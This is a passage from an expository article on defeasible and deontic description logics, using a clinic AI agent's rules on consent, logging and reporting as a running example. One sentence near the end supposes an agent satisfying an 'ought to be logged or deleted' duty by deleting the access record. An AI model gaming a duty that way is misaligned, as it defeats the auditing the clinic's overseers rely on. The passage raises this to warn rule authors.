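| typical accesses have a log entry? | All three | Yes |
| typical night-time accesses have a log entry? | All three | Yes |
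| typical emergency accesses lack consent? | Rank 1 only | Yes |
| typical emergency accesses have a log entry? | Rank 1 only | No |

The night-time answer follows from the presumption of typicality. No statement mentions the night, so a night-time access can satisfy all three defaults, and the logging default applies to it. For emergency accesses, the program has to remove one of the two consent defaults, and it does so by dropping all of rank 0. This also removes the logging default, which has the same rank, and leaves only the other consent default.

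The "no" in the last row means that the conclusion does not follow. The program would also answer "no" if the managers asked whether typical emergency accesses *lack* a log entry. The lowest possible heights of the different kinds of access show why:

| Height | Accesses |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary accesses with consent and a log entry |
| 1 | Ordinary accesses that lack consent, a log entry or both; emergency accesses without consent, with or without a log entry |
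| 2 | Emergency accesses with consent, with or without a log entry |

The lowest emergency accesses with a log entry and the lowest ones without are both at height 1. Neither group is more typical than the other, so the default that emergency accesses normally have a log entry doesn't hold, and neither does the default that they normally lack one.

### The drowning problem

Logicians call this the drowning problem: a class that is exceptional in one respect also loses unrelated defaults. In the textbook case, birds typically fly and have wings, but penguins are birds that typically do not fly. Under rational closure, it follows that robins typically have wings, but not that penguins do. Meyer and colleagues describe this as a failure of the "presumption of independence", under which a bird that is unusual in one way would keep its other defaults.

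It also affects members of a class that are exceptional only within that class. *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* (Casini and Straccia, 2026) gives an example in which young people are typically happy, while drug users are typically young and typically not happy. It does not follow that happy drug users are typically young, because they break one default about drug users, so the other no longer applies to them.

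Accesses without consent have the same problem at the clinic, even when there is no emergency. Such an access violates the consent default, so the program drops rank 0, which includes the logging default. These are probably the accesses the privacy officer most wants to see in the log.

A harmless-looking addition can also cause drowning. Suppose someone notices that most accesses happen by day and adds the default that typical accesses do not happen at night. Night-time accesses violate this default, so they have rank 1 and the reasoner no longer infers by default that they have a log entry. This happens even though the new default is true of the clinic's working hours and does not mention logging. Authors should therefore be wary of adding background facts as defaults about a class that their rules use.

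If the managers add the reporting rule as Access ⊓ ¬Consented ⊏~ Reported, its class is exceptional and the rule gets rank 1. Typical emergency accesses lack consent, so the reasoner concludes that they are in Reported. The doctor and the privacy officer disagreed about this, and the formula settles it in the privacy officer's favour, although the managers never decided it. Typical emergency accesses would then appear in a report but not necessarily in the log.

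One can defend rational closure as a cautious way to make predictions. Once we know that something is unusual in one respect, we have some reason to doubt our other expectations about it. Staff who are rushing to save a patient, for example, may forget the log. But the managers' logging rule is not a prediction, and they would not accept an emergency as a reason to stop applying it. Booth and colleagues call rational closure the basic form of entailment for defaults, on which forms that draw more conclusions can build. Some of those, such as lexicographic closure, keep the unrelated defaults.

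### Conflicts between equally specific defaults

Rational closure resolves a conflict between two defaults when one is about a more specific class than the other. If both are about the same class, neither takes priority. Suppose the privacy officer adds EmergencyAccess ⊏~ Reported and the doctor adds EmergencyAccess ⊏~ ¬Reported. No emergency access can satisfy both, however many other defaults the program drops, so all the defaults about emergency accesses get infinite rank. Step 4 turns them into strict inclusions, which makes the class EmergencyAccess empty.

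This leaves no typical emergency accesses, just as the strict rules left no PhD students. Anything follows about an empty class, so the defaults entail both that typical emergency accesses have a log entry and that they lack one. A program that uses rational closure should therefore report every default of infinite rank to the people who wrote the rules, since such a default usually means that two of them have written incompatible rules.

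An empty class can make other classes empty through relations, so step 4 starts again from the beginning. Suppose the clinic also has a default that typical night shifts include an emergency access. Night shifts cause no problem in the first round. But once EmergencyAccess is empty, no night shift can include one, so the second round makes the class of night shifts empty too. An earlier algorithm by Casini and Straccia ranked the defaults only once, so it gave wrong answers in some such cases. Meyer and colleagues corrected this by repeating the ranking.

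### Related things and named individuals

Rational closure in ALC is also weak at passing defaults along a relation. Suppose typical accesses open a medical record, and typical medical records have a named author. It does not follow that typical accesses open a record with a named author, though one would expect it to. Meyer and colleagues, citing work by Maximilian Pensel and Anni-Yasmin Turhan, trace the problem to the strict counterparts in step 1, which require the access, but not the record it opens, to satisfy the defaults.

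Casini and Straccia show that rule authors can avoid this in DL-Lite, a family of simpler description logics, by using a separate relation to link accesses to these records. The records linked by that relation then form a class with its own rank, and the default about authors applies to them. If those records turn out to be exceptional, the conclusion is correctly withdrawn.

Another difficulty is that lowering one named individual's rank can raise another's, so there may be more than one way to give individuals the lowest ranks that the recorded facts allow. Suppose typical nurses are on duty and have swapped shifts only with people who are off duty. Ana and Ben are nurses, and the rota records that Ana swapped with Ben. If Ana is typical, Ben is off duty and therefore not typical. If Ben is typical, he is on duty, so Ana is not typical. *On Rational Closure in Description Logics of Typicality*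 considers every minimal assignment of ranks and accepts only what follows from all of them, so the reasoner would not conclude that Ana is on duty, or that Ben is. Casini and Straccia prove that the two versions of DL-Lite they study always have a single minimal assignment, so the difficulty does not arise there.

A single access can cause a more serious problem for the clinic. Suppose access-18 is an ordinary access with an empty consent field. Nothing prevents it from being a typical access, so the reasoner gives it rank 0 and concludes that the patient consented. This conclusion follows correctly from Access ⊏~ Consented, which describes what accesses are typically like, but it is a dangerous basis for opening someone's medical record because the agent would treat the empty field as permission. The managers meant that each access *should* have consent. Expressing that requires a separate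 notation for duties, and Casini and colleagues adapt the algorithm to one.

### What the computation costs

Ranking the clinic's three defaults takes four questions to an ordinary reasoner, three in the first pass and one in the second. Finding out about log entries for emergency accesses takes three more. Casini and Straccia show that in DL-Lite the number of questions needed for ranking grows at most with the cube of the number of defaults. Typical rule sets should need far fewer, since each pass takes one question per remaining default and most defaults are likely to drop out in the first few passes. The program can store the ranks and reuse them until the rules change.

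The total computing time therefore depends mainly on how hard each question is. In ALC, ordinary reasoning is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take time exponential in the size of the knowledge base. Meyer and colleagues prove that checking what follows under rational closure is EXPTIME-complete too. *On Rational Closure in Description Logics of Typicality* gives an exponential-time algorithm that also covers named individuals. These worst-case results are little help in predicting how long a particular clinic would wait for an answer.

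Simpler logics, such as the one underlying OWL EL, a restricted version of OWL, have much better guarantees. For that logic, Giordano and Theseider Dupré compute rational closure in polynomial time by translating the knowledge base into Datalog, a rule language for databases, provided that **T** appears only on the left of inclusions. Casini and Straccia accept that work on this logic can find the ranks in polynomial time, but object that it does not specify how Datalog would perform the last step, deciding what follows. Even with the restriction on **T**, some knowledge bases have an inconsistent rational closure. Under a related semantics that considers only certain minimal models, questions about individuals are much harder to answer in the general case.

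Casini and Straccia's own result, from June 2026, concerns large collections of data. They add defaults to two versions of DL-Lite, the family of logics behind OWL QL, designed for querying databases through an ontology. With the rules and the query held fixed, answering the query stays in AC0 in the size of the data. AC0 is a very low complexity class that includes evaluating a fixed SQL query, so an ordinary database can answer the query. The computation needed grows polynomially with the number of rules. If the query can grow as well, the problem is NP-complete, as it already was without defaults.

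The method first computes a rank for each class and each individual, and stores the individuals' ranks in a database table. It then rewrites each query to use them. If the clinic asks for all accesses that it can presume to have a log entry, the rewritten query quickly returns those already recorded as logged and those of rank 0. Suppose access-17 is recorded as an emergency access, with no information about a log entry. It has rank 1, so the query leaves it out, which is exactly the drowning problem.

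DL-Lite achieves this speed by allowing fewer kinds of statements. The clinic's statement that opening an unconscious patient's record counts as an emergency access has ∃concerns.Unconscious on its left-hand side, which OWL EL allows but DL-Lite does not. A clinic using DL-Lite would have to record in the data whether each access is an emergency, or have another program work that out beforehand.

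### Available reasoners

Authors who want to try rational closure can use a plug-in for Protégé, a widely used ontology editor. Kody Moodley, one of Meyer's co-authors, hosts the plug-in's code publicly. Meyer and colleagues write that it scales well in practice. They give no running times but cite separate experiments, including those in a 2017 technical report from the University of Cape Town.

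For DL-Lite, Casini and Straccia leave implementation and measurements to future work, and suggest building on Ontop or Mastro, two systems that query databases through ontologies. Their complexity result makes fast answers plausible, but it does not establish how long it takes to rank the individuals in a hospital's database or to update those ranks as the agent opens new records. A clinic that wanted its agent to consult the rules before each access would have to time these steps on its own data.

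## Choosing how exceptions affect other defaults

Most accesses at the clinic happen while reception is open, and the managers add a default to record this. Their knowledge base now has five statements:

- EmergencyAccess ⊑ Access
- Access ⊏~ Consented
- Access ⊏~ Logged
- Access ⊏~ InOfficeHours
- EmergencyAccess ⊏~ ¬Consented

The managers want the reasoner to presume that an emergency access has a log entry. They don't want it to presume that the access falls inside or outside office hours, because emergencies happen at any time.

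Under rational closure, both presumptions disappear. The new default has rank 0, like the other two about accesses in general, and the reasoner drops every default of that rank when it considers an emergency access. The managers therefore get the answer they wanted about office hours but the wrong one about the log. Logicians have developed several alternatives that drop fewer defaults.

### Exceptions to one rule

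In everyday speech, an exception is an exception to some generalisation, and *Know your exceptions*, by Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, bases its definition on this. Penguins are exceptions to "birds fly" and cuckoos to "birds build nests", so a class such as Bird can have a separate class of exceptions for each generalisation. Rational closure, by contrast, has only one scale of typicality, so an emergency access that is unusual in lacking consent counts as unusual in every respect.

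Sacco and colleagues also distinguish exceptions from counter-examples and errors. If someone claims that people can reach a school only by bus or train, and Bob arrives by car, the claim is false and Bob is a counter-example. If every student has a unique card number but the register gives Alice another student's number, the register contains an error. Eve, a PhD student with a bursary, is an exception to "students have no salary" because we want to keep both the general statement and the fact about her.

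Suppose the clinic's data include an access without a log entry. The logging system may have crashed, the agent may have opened a dummy record during a test, or the staff may have stopped keeping the log months ago. A reasoner cannot tell these cases apart. In each one, it keeps the default and treats the access as untypical. Someone at the clinic has to review such cases, or nobody will notice when a default has stopped being true.

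### Lexicographic closure

Daniel Lehmann's *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* proposes lexicographic closure to address the drowning problem. This method uses the same ranks as rational closure but does not drop a whole rank at once. The reasoner looks for the cases that break the fewest defaults at the highest rank and moves down a rank only to settle a tie.

| Emergency access | Breaks at rank 1 | Breaks at rank 0 |
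|---|---|---|
| No consent, log entry, in office hours | 0 | 1 |
| No consent, log entry, outside office hours | 0 | 2 |
| No consent, no log entry, in office hours | 0 | 2 |
| No consent, no log entry, outside office hours | 0 | 3 |
| Consent, log entry, in office hours | 1 | 0 |

The access in the top row is the most typical. The access in the bottom row also breaks only one default, but that default has the higher rank. Lexicographic closure therefore keeps both presumptions, that emergency accesses typically have a log entry and that they typically fall in office hours. Lehmann shows that rational closure fits the same scheme if the reasoner compares cases only by the highest rank at which they break a default. The first four rows then tie, so nothing follows about the log or the time of day.

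Lehmann argues for keeping such defaults with an example structured like the clinic's. If *p* is normally *x* and normally *y*, but *p* with *q* is normally not *x*, we should still expect *p* with *q* to be *y*, "as there is no reason to think otherwise". The managers do have a reason to think otherwise about office hours, but it is not in the knowledge base.

Lehmann also distinguishes two readings of a default. On the prototypical reading, "birds fly" describes typical birds, and we can conclude nothing from it about a bird that we know to be untypical. On the presumptive reading, we presume that any bird flies unless we have evidence that it doesn't. Rational closure formalises the prototypical reading and lexicographic closure the presumptive one. The clinic's managers seem to intend the presumptive reading for the default that every access has a log entry, and the prototypical reading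 for the default that accesses happen in office hours. The symbol ⊏~ does not show which reading is meant, and each closure applies a single reading to every default.

Because lexicographic closure counts defaults, its answers depend on how the author divides up the rules. The KLM postulates make Access ⊏~ Consented ⊓ Logged equivalent to two separate defaults about consent and logging. But if the managers write the combined version, an emergency access violates the whole default, and they can no longer presume that the access was logged.

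Adding a redundant default can cause the same problem. Suppose a clerk adds a default that accesses typically have both consent and a log entry or have neither. This already follows from the existing defaults. But an emergency access without consent must now violate either the clerk's default or the logging default. These violations are equally serious, so the reasoner no longer presumes a log entry. Lehmann thinks this sensitivity is probably a drawback, but one that comes with any presumptive reading.

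Lexicographic closure also takes more computation. *Reasoning about exceptions in ontologies* (Giordano and Gliozzi, 2018) explains that the reasoner must consider all the equally good sets of defaults to keep, called bases, and that there may be exponentially many of them. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (Leisegang, Meyer and Varzinczak, 2026) gives the complexity for propositional logic as P^NP-complete, which roughly means that a program could answer in polynomial time if it had instant answers to problems such as Boolean satisfiability.

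Some methods avoid drowning with less computation. Giordano and Gliozzi propose a "skeptical closure" that builds a single base, starting with the highest-ranked defaults and adding lower ones only when they are consistent with what is already there. The number of calls to the reasoner grows only polynomially. On the clinic's statements, this method keeps both presumptions because the logging and office-hours defaults don't conflict with anything. It can yield fewer conclusions than lexicographic closure when defaults of equal rank conflict. For simple description logics, *A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure* (2018) recommends translating the knowledge base into a network of strict and defeasible links between classes. This method avoids drowning and stays tractable, whereas the paper reports finding no tractable procedure for lexicographic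 closure.

### DL^N

Description logics can also give each class its own standard of normality. *Defeasible reasoning in Description Logics* (Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro, 2020) describes one such system, DL^N, for people who maintain ontologies and access policies. For any class C, DL^N adds a class NC of normal Cs. The reasoner goes through the defaults in order of priority, usually with the more specific ones first, and applies each default to NC unless that default, together with those of higher priority, would leave NC empty.

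To work out what is true of normal emergency accesses, the reasoner first applies the default that they lack consent. Adding the default that accesses have consent would then leave the class empty, so the more specific default overrides it. The logging and office-hours defaults cause no conflict, so the reasoner applies both. Bonatti and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with *situs inversus*, a condition in which the heart is on the right side of the chest. People with the condition are exceptions to the default that the heart is on the left, but the reasoner still concludes that they normally have a nose.

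DL^N handles unresolved conflicts differently from the other methods. The privacy officer's and the doctor's defaults about reporting emergency accesses conflict, and neither is more specific, so DL^N applies both and the class of *normal* emergency accesses becomes empty. Emergency accesses can still exist, and an ontology editor's usual check for empty classes finds the problem. Under Lehmann's lexicographic closure, the reasoner would draw no conclusion about reporting. Bonatti and colleagues object that this hides the gap in the rules from the people who could fill it. Their objection is strong for rules that govern an agent, because the managers would want to know about the disagreement before an emergency.

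Leisegang and colleagues present a logic that can record such a disagreement without resolving it. Each default can belong to a standpoint, so the clinic could attribute one reporting default to the privacy officer and the other to the doctor. They show how to compute both rational and lexicographic closure for this logic. The agent would still need to know whose standpoint to follow.

DL^N also lets authors choose the priorities. A clinic could, for example, let newer rules override older ones, as often happens in law. The method keeps reasoning tractable in the simpler description logics, including those behind OWL EL and OWL QL. But authors have to resolve every conflict that the priorities leave open. Until they do, anything follows about normal emergency accesses, as it did about the empty class under rational closure. DL^N satisfies all the KLM postulates only under extra conditions.

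### Default logic and defeaters

Reiter's default logic gives a different result. Suppose the reasoner knows only that access-20 is an emergency access. The logging and office-hours defaults both apply, and nothing contradicts them. The two consent defaults block each other, as the defaults about Ben did, and produce two extensions, one in which the patient has consented and one in which the patient has not. Both extensions contain the log entry and the office hours, so a reasoner that accepts only what every extension contains will presume both but conclude nothing about consent.

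*On Specificity in Default Logic* identifies the principle that fails here, which is that if all we know about a case is α, and we have a default from α to β, we should conclude β. Many systems that respect specificity satisfy this principle, but default logic does not. The clinic has a default specifically about consent in emergencies, but a reasoner that knows only that there is an emergency can't use it.

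Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo responded with semi-normal defaults, whose justification includes a condition besides the conclusion. The managers could write that if something is an access, and it is consistent to assume that it has consent *and is not an emergency access*, then it has consent. This default doesn't apply to access-20, so only the extension without consent remains. Adding the same condition to the office-hours default removes the unwanted presumption about time. Lehmann objects that even a single semi-normal default can violate rational monotonicity, so an author who wants all the KLM postulates to hold can't use semi-normal defaults.

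Default logic has one advantage for an auditor. Suppose the privacy officer is looking for unlogged accesses among system events that have no log entry. Under rational closure, lexicographic closure and DL^N, the reasoner uses Access ⊏~ Logged in reverse and presumes that such an event is not an access. That is a reasonable guess about events in general, but it would lead the officer to dismiss the accesses they are trying to find. In Reiter's default logic, a default applies only when its prerequisite is known, so the reasoner draws no conclusion about whether the event is an access.

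Rules with explicit priorities and defeaters come from defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s. A defeater is a rule that can block a conclusion but never supports the opposite one. A conclusion stands if some applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule or defeater against it loses to a stronger applicable rule. The clinic would write its four defaults as rules and state that the rule about consent in emergencies beats the general one. The reasoner then presumes that an emergency access has a log entry and happens in office hours. If the managers add a defeater from "emergency access" against "in office hours", the reasoner stops presuming that emergency accesses happen in office hours, but it does not conclude that they happen outside those hours.

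### The verdicts on emergency accesses

In this table, "no" means that the conclusion does not follow, and not that its opposite does.

| Method | Log entry? | In office hours? | No consent? | Cost to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The managers' intention | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Rational closure | No | No | Yes | Restating every default that should survive an exception |
| Lexicographic closure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conclusions that depend on how the rules are split up, and slower reasoning |
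| DL^N | Yes | Yes | Yes | Resolving every conflict that the priorities leave open |
| Default logic, ordinary defaults | Yes | Yes | No | Writing exceptions into the defaults, because specificity has no effect |
| Rules with a priority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stating each priority |
| Rules with a priority and a defeater | Yes | No | Yes | Foreseeing each presumption that needs blocking |

Only the last row matches the managers' intention, and it does so because they added a defeater for that purpose.

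### Two defaults with the same form

No method that works only from the form of the five statements could have matched it. Swapping the names Logged and InOfficeHours throughout the knowledge base gives the same five statements, so a method that derives EmergencyAccess ⊏~ Logged from them must also derive EmergencyAccess ⊏~ InOfficeHours. Specificity can't break the tie, because both defaults are about the class Access. The managers can tell the two defaults apart because they know what a log is for and when emergencies happen.

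One can object that the managers have simply said too little, and in a sense this is right. With a suitable change, each method gives the intended answers:

- **Rational closure:** add EmergencyAccess ⊏~ Logged.
- **Lexicographic closure or DL^N:** replace the office-hours default with Access ⊓ ¬EmergencyAccess ⊏~ InOfficeHours.
- **Default logic:** add "not an emergency access" to the justifications of the general consent default and the office-hours default.
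- **Prioritised rules:** add the defeater.

Emergency accesses are untypical, so the reasoner assumes by default that an access is not an emergency. A strict rule with the same exception would require proof that the access is not an emergency.

Benferhat, Dubois and Prade base a method on this objection in *Expressing independence in a possibilistic framework and its application to default reasoning*. Rule writers state which properties are independent of each other, and these statements become additional, more specific defaults that restore the blocked ones. The managers could state that logging does not depend on whether there is an emergency, but make no such statement about office hours.

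Circumscription, McCarthy's method of assuming as little abnormality as possible, can also supply the missing information. The managers could use one class of abnormal accesses for both the consent and office-hours defaults, and another for the logging default. If they also give the emergency default priority, an emergency access falls only into the first class, so it loses the presumptions of consent and office hours but keeps its log entry. As Sacco and colleagues point out, circumscription also represents exceptions explicitly, so the privacy officer could ask for a list of them. One side effect of the grouping is that a routine access without consent would lose the presumption of office hours too.

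These additions settle only the cases that someone anticipated. Suppose the managers use rational closure and add EmergencyAccess ⊏~ Logged, and then a badly hurt patient arrives who is awake and consents. Her case violates the default that emergency accesses lack consent. The reasoner therefore drops all the rank 1 defaults, including the new one about logging, and again does not presume a log entry. In the worst case, the managers have to consider every default for every exceptional class and the exceptions within those classes.

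The choice of method therefore determines what happens in cases that nobody considered. Under rational closure, an oversight usually makes the agent drop a presumption the clinic wanted, such as the log entry. Under lexicographic closure or DL^N, the agent may instead keep an unwanted one. For example, it might presume that an emergency access at three in the morning falls in office hours, and send its notification to an empty reception desk. The managers have to judge which mistake would do more harm, and the answer may differ from one default to another.

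### The Yale shooting problem

AI researchers ran into a similar difficulty in 1986, when Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University published an example about a shooting. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then fires it at a person who is alive. Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them. Otherwise, by default, facts stay the same when something happens. This default is meant to save the author from listing everything an event leaves unchanged.

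The intended conclusion is that the gun stays loaded during the wait and the victim dies. But a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim stays alive also satisfies nearly all the defaults. Each story has one exception to the rule that facts persist, since the victim stops being alive in the first and the gun stops being loaded in the second. Hanks and McDermott showed that neither default logic nor circumscription favours the intended story, so it follows only that the victim dies or the gun becomes unloaded.

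The reasoning was correct, but the people who wrote the rules would have rejected the result. As with logging and office hours, the two defaults have the same form. Counting exceptions doesn't help, because each story has exactly one.

The same problem could arise with consent at the clinic. A patient signs a consent form on Monday, nothing happens on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent asks to open her record, which nobody has read. If her consent is still valid, the request succeeds and the record is no longer unread. By default, consent stays valid and an unread record stays unread. A reasoner with only these defaults cannot rule out that her consent lapsed on Tuesday for no reason.

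Yoav Shoham's solution was to prefer stories in which exceptions happen as late as possible, so that the gun stays loaded until someone fires it. Henry Kautz's example of a stolen car shows the weakness of this preference. If a driver parks a car and later finds it gone, the preference implies that the thief took it at the last possible moment. Later work added information about what causes what: firing a loaded gun causes death, but waiting does not unload it. This is again knowledge about the subject matter that the original defaults lacked.

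### Defaults across relations

Lexicographic closure, like rational closure, does not apply defaults to related things. Suppose every agent at the clinic opens records, and records are typically encrypted. It still doesn't follow that typical agents open encrypted records, just as it did not follow earlier that typical accesses open a record with a named author. Lexicographic closure counts the defaults that the agent breaks, and the encryption default is about the record. According to *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019), Maximilian Pensel and Anni-Yasmin Turhan developed stronger versions of rational closure that do apply defaults to related things in EL, a simple description logic closely related to OWL EL.

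The stronger conclusion is sometimes wrong. The clinic may have a maintenance agent that opens only records whose encryption has failed. If nobody has recorded this, a reasoner that always carries defaults across relations will presume that the agent handles encrypted records, and another program may then let the agent send its records over an open network.

Bonatti and colleagues argue that the author should control this inference. In DL^N, the managers can write Agent ⊑ ∃opens.NRecord, which states that every agent opens at least one *normal* record. Since normal records are encrypted, every agent then opens at least one encrypted record. If the managers write Record instead of NRecord, nothing follows about encryption. They can choose for each relation, but they have to remember that they have this choice.

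### Several best models for named individuals

Evidence about consent can raise the same difficulty as the two nurses who swapped shifts, where making one typical made the other untypical. Suppose entry-41 in the clinic's files records that a patient agreed to let the agent open her record, and entry-42 records that she refused. Entries are typically correct, and a correct entry can contradict only incorrect ones. In one best model, entry-41 is typical and therefore correct, so entry-42 is incorrect, and in the other the reverse holds.

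If the reasoner accepts only what holds in both models, it concludes that one of the entries is correct, but not which one. A program could instead go through the entries in a fixed order and make each one as typical as it can. It would then give a definite answer, but the answer would depend on the numbering. The program would conclude that the patient consented if it started from entry-41, and that she refused if it started from entry-42. A clinic that uses such a program should find out what order it follows.

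DL^N avoids the problem because it treats a named individual as normal only if the knowledge base specifies this. It always produces a single set of conclusions, whereas Bonatti and colleagues list rational closure among the methods that may produce several. The drawback is that DL^N also produces no default conclusions about access-17 or any other individual until someone states that it is normal. That may be an advantage for consent, because a missing consent form then leads to no presumption about what the patient wanted.

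### How people reason with defaults

People write the rules and have to predict their effects, so they might prefer the method that best matches how people reason. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock writes that the early systems from AI "could not possibly be right as accounts of human cognition", because people use more kinds of defeasible reasoning than those systems allow.

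Experimental results are mixed. In 2002, *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* compared people's inferences with System P (the six KLM postulates for preferential reasoning) and with rational monotonicity. The answers were consistent with everything the experiment could test except Cut, a principle that follows from the six postulates. Under Cut, if Cs are typically Ds, and Cs that are Ds are typically Es, then Cs are typically Es. People's answers fitted Cut with only one of the two kinds of content in the experiment. The experiment could not test left logical equivalence.

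*An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies* describes two ways to go beyond System P, one equivalent to rational closure and the other based on the lexicographic ordering. Its experiment used thirteen patterns of inference to test three properties, including property inheritance, which means that an exceptional subclass keeps the wider class's defaults unrelated to the exception. The results supported the psychological relevance of all three properties, and again of System P. On inheritance, then, people's judgments favour lexicographic closure over rational closure.

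In *Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning* (2020), Baker, Denny and colleagues found much less agreement with the postulates. They ran three online surveys through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and sought 30 responses to each. Participants read some premises, judged whether a conclusion followed, and usually explained why. The survey on defaults presented five KLM postulates both as everyday stories and with letters in place of the content. Only one of the five matched people's answers in both forms. The other two surveys covered belief revision, where new information shows that an earlier belief was wrong, and belief update, where the world has changed. Three of eight postulates for revision and four of eight for update matched people's answers in both forms.

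Each survey had a small sample of thirty people, and the test was demanding because a postulate had to succeed in both forms to count. The wording may also have mattered. One story question asks whether Cathy will use an oven if she has a cake to bake, which people can answer from what they know about cakes. Its abstract counterpart asks whether "if C then B" follows from "if A then B" and "if C then A".

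Lehmann used meaningless letters in most examples to avoid this problem. When the letters stand for something familiar, we can't tell whether a conclusion comes from the form of the statements or from knowledge of the world. The clinic's two defaults would make a good test. People who read about logs and office hours would probably expect a log entry for an emergency access and make no assumption about the time. If they saw A, B and C instead of the names, they would have no basis for treating the two defaults differently.

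## Adding duties, permissions and violations

The default Access ⊏~ Consented makes the reasoner presume consent, but the clinic's managers meant to require it. Their requirement would apply even if few accesses had consent, so they need a notation that distinguishes "ought" from "usually".

### Why "typically" and "ought" need separate orderings

Defaults order accesses from more to less typical. Duties need an order from more to less compliant, and the two orders often differ. A night-time access with consent and a log entry is unusual, but it breaks no rule. If the staff stop keeping the log over the summer, unlogged accesses become typical, but each one still breaks the logging rule. With a single order, a reasoner can't determine whether an access ranks low because it is unusual or because it breaks a rule.

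When someone doesn't do what a rule asks, the case may be an exception or a violation. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) takes an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which people ought to return what they have borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. A borrower who keeps the weapon for that reason is an exception, because the rule was never meant for such a case. A borrower who keeps it because he likes it commits a violation, because the rule applies to him. In both cases, the weapon is not returned. At the clinic, an emergency access and an access out of curiosity can both fall under ¬Consented, but only the emergency access is an exception.

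The difference matters because a violation can create new duties. The clinic's reporting rule is at least partly a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because someone has broken another duty. The best-known logic of obligation cannot handle such duties.

### Chisholm's paradox

Standard deontic logic divides possible worlds into ideal ones and the rest. As Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) summarise it in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, something is obligatory if it holds in every ideal world and forbidden if it holds in none. The logic also assumes there is always at least one ideal world, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

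In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, whose neighbours need help. With *g* for "Jones goes to help", *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming" and O for "it ought to be that", the usual translation is:

1. Jones ought to go: O*g*
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(*g* → *t*)
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬*g* → O¬*t*
4. He does not go: ¬*g*

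In English, the four statements are consistent and none follows from the others, but in standard deontic logic they contradict each other. Statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones goes and tells the neighbours in every ideal world, so he ought to tell them. Statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to tell them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why the quick repairs fail. If we drop the assumption that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, the conflict about telling remains, and from it we can derive that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. If we rewrite statement 2 as *g* → O*t*, it follows from statement 4 alone, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If we rewrite statement 3 as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from statement 1.

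Even without a contradiction, the logic can give strange results. In the encyclopedia's example, someone breaks a promise and therefore ought to apologise. The logic derives that this person ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it. Likewise, the clinic's agent would have a duty both to have consent and to report that it has none.

This happens because there are only two grades of world, ideal and not ideal. Every access in an ideal world has consent, so the ideal worlds don't show what should happen after an access without it. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) quotes the philosophers Paul McNamara and Frederik Van De Putte, who call such cases "the booster rocket that provided the escape velocity deontic logic needed". One response was to rank worlds from better to worse and read "if A, then it ought to be that B" as "B holds in the best of the worlds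 where A holds". Jones ought not to tell his neighbours if he stays at home, because in the best worlds where he stays at home, he doesn't mislead them. Defaults use the same kind of ranking, with "more typical" in place of "better".

### Deontic Defeasible Description Logic

In July 2026 Casini and colleagues brought the two rankings together in one description logic. Every individual has one height for how well it fits our expectations and another, independent height for how well it complies with the norms, which are the duties and permissions in the knowledge base. Besides strict inclusions and defaults, an author can write two new kinds of statement:

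- C ⊏~N D, a conditional obligation: Cs ought to be Ds. It holds when the most compliant Cs are all Ds.
- C ⊏~P D, a conditional permission: Cs may be Ds. It holds when at least one of the most compliant Cs is a D, or when there are no Cs at all.

If C has members, it follows that Cs may be Ds exactly when it is false that they ought *not* to be Ds, so permission here is the absence of a prohibition.

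The clinic can now treat office hours as an expectation and logging as a duty, so the two statements no longer have the same form. An access at three in the morning is unexpected, but it still ought to have a log entry.

A reasoner can also combine the two rankings to derive presumptive obligations, of the form "presumably, Cs ought to be Ds". It takes the most typical Cs, selects the most compliant of those, and checks whether they are all Ds. Suppose the clinic expects emergency accesses to lack consent and has a duty to report accesses without consent. Then emergency accesses *presumably* ought to be reported, because the typical ones lack consent. The obligation does not follow without "presumably", because some emergency accesses may have consent.

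The decision procedure adapts the one for rational closure. A class is exceptional if its members can't comply with all the norms at once. Casini and colleagues illustrate this with a prohibition on killing, a duty to kill gently if one kills, and a killer's right to a defence in court. The prohibition has rank 0, and the other two norms have rank 1 because they concern people who have broken it.

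Permissions add a step before the program tests the duties. If nobody could use a permission without breaking a duty of the current rank, the program marks the permission as exceptional and records that no fully compliant thing belongs to the permission's class. It repeats this step until no more permissions become exceptional. To find out what a class ought to be, the program drops ranks until the class is consistent with the remaining ones, as before.

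The expectations and the norms have separate rankings, which affect each other only when one of them shows that some class must be empty. The program then adds the emptiness of that class as a strict inclusion and computes both rankings again. Deciding whether a statement follows is EXPTIME-complete, the same as in ALC without defaults or duties. The logic does not yet cover named individuals, so it can give the duties for a class of accesses but not for a single access such as access-17.

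It also has an old puzzle about obligation, which the philosopher Alf Ross raised in 1941. If the most compliant accesses are all logged, then they are all either logged or deleted from the system, so every access "ought to be logged or deleted". An agent that treated this conclusion as an instruction could delete the access and count its duty as done. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) avoids the puzzle by allowing only duties about single facts, with no "or". Description logics allow "or", so the clinic should take the agent's instructions from the duties its managers wrote and be careful with weaker conclusions that follow from them.

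### The clinic's norms before and after the emergency rule

Casini and colleagues do not discuss a clinic. The results below come from working through their procedures by hand on four statements:

- EmergencyAccess ⊑ Access
- Access ⊏~N Consented
- Access ⊏~N Logged
- Access ⊓ ¬Consented ⊏~N Reported

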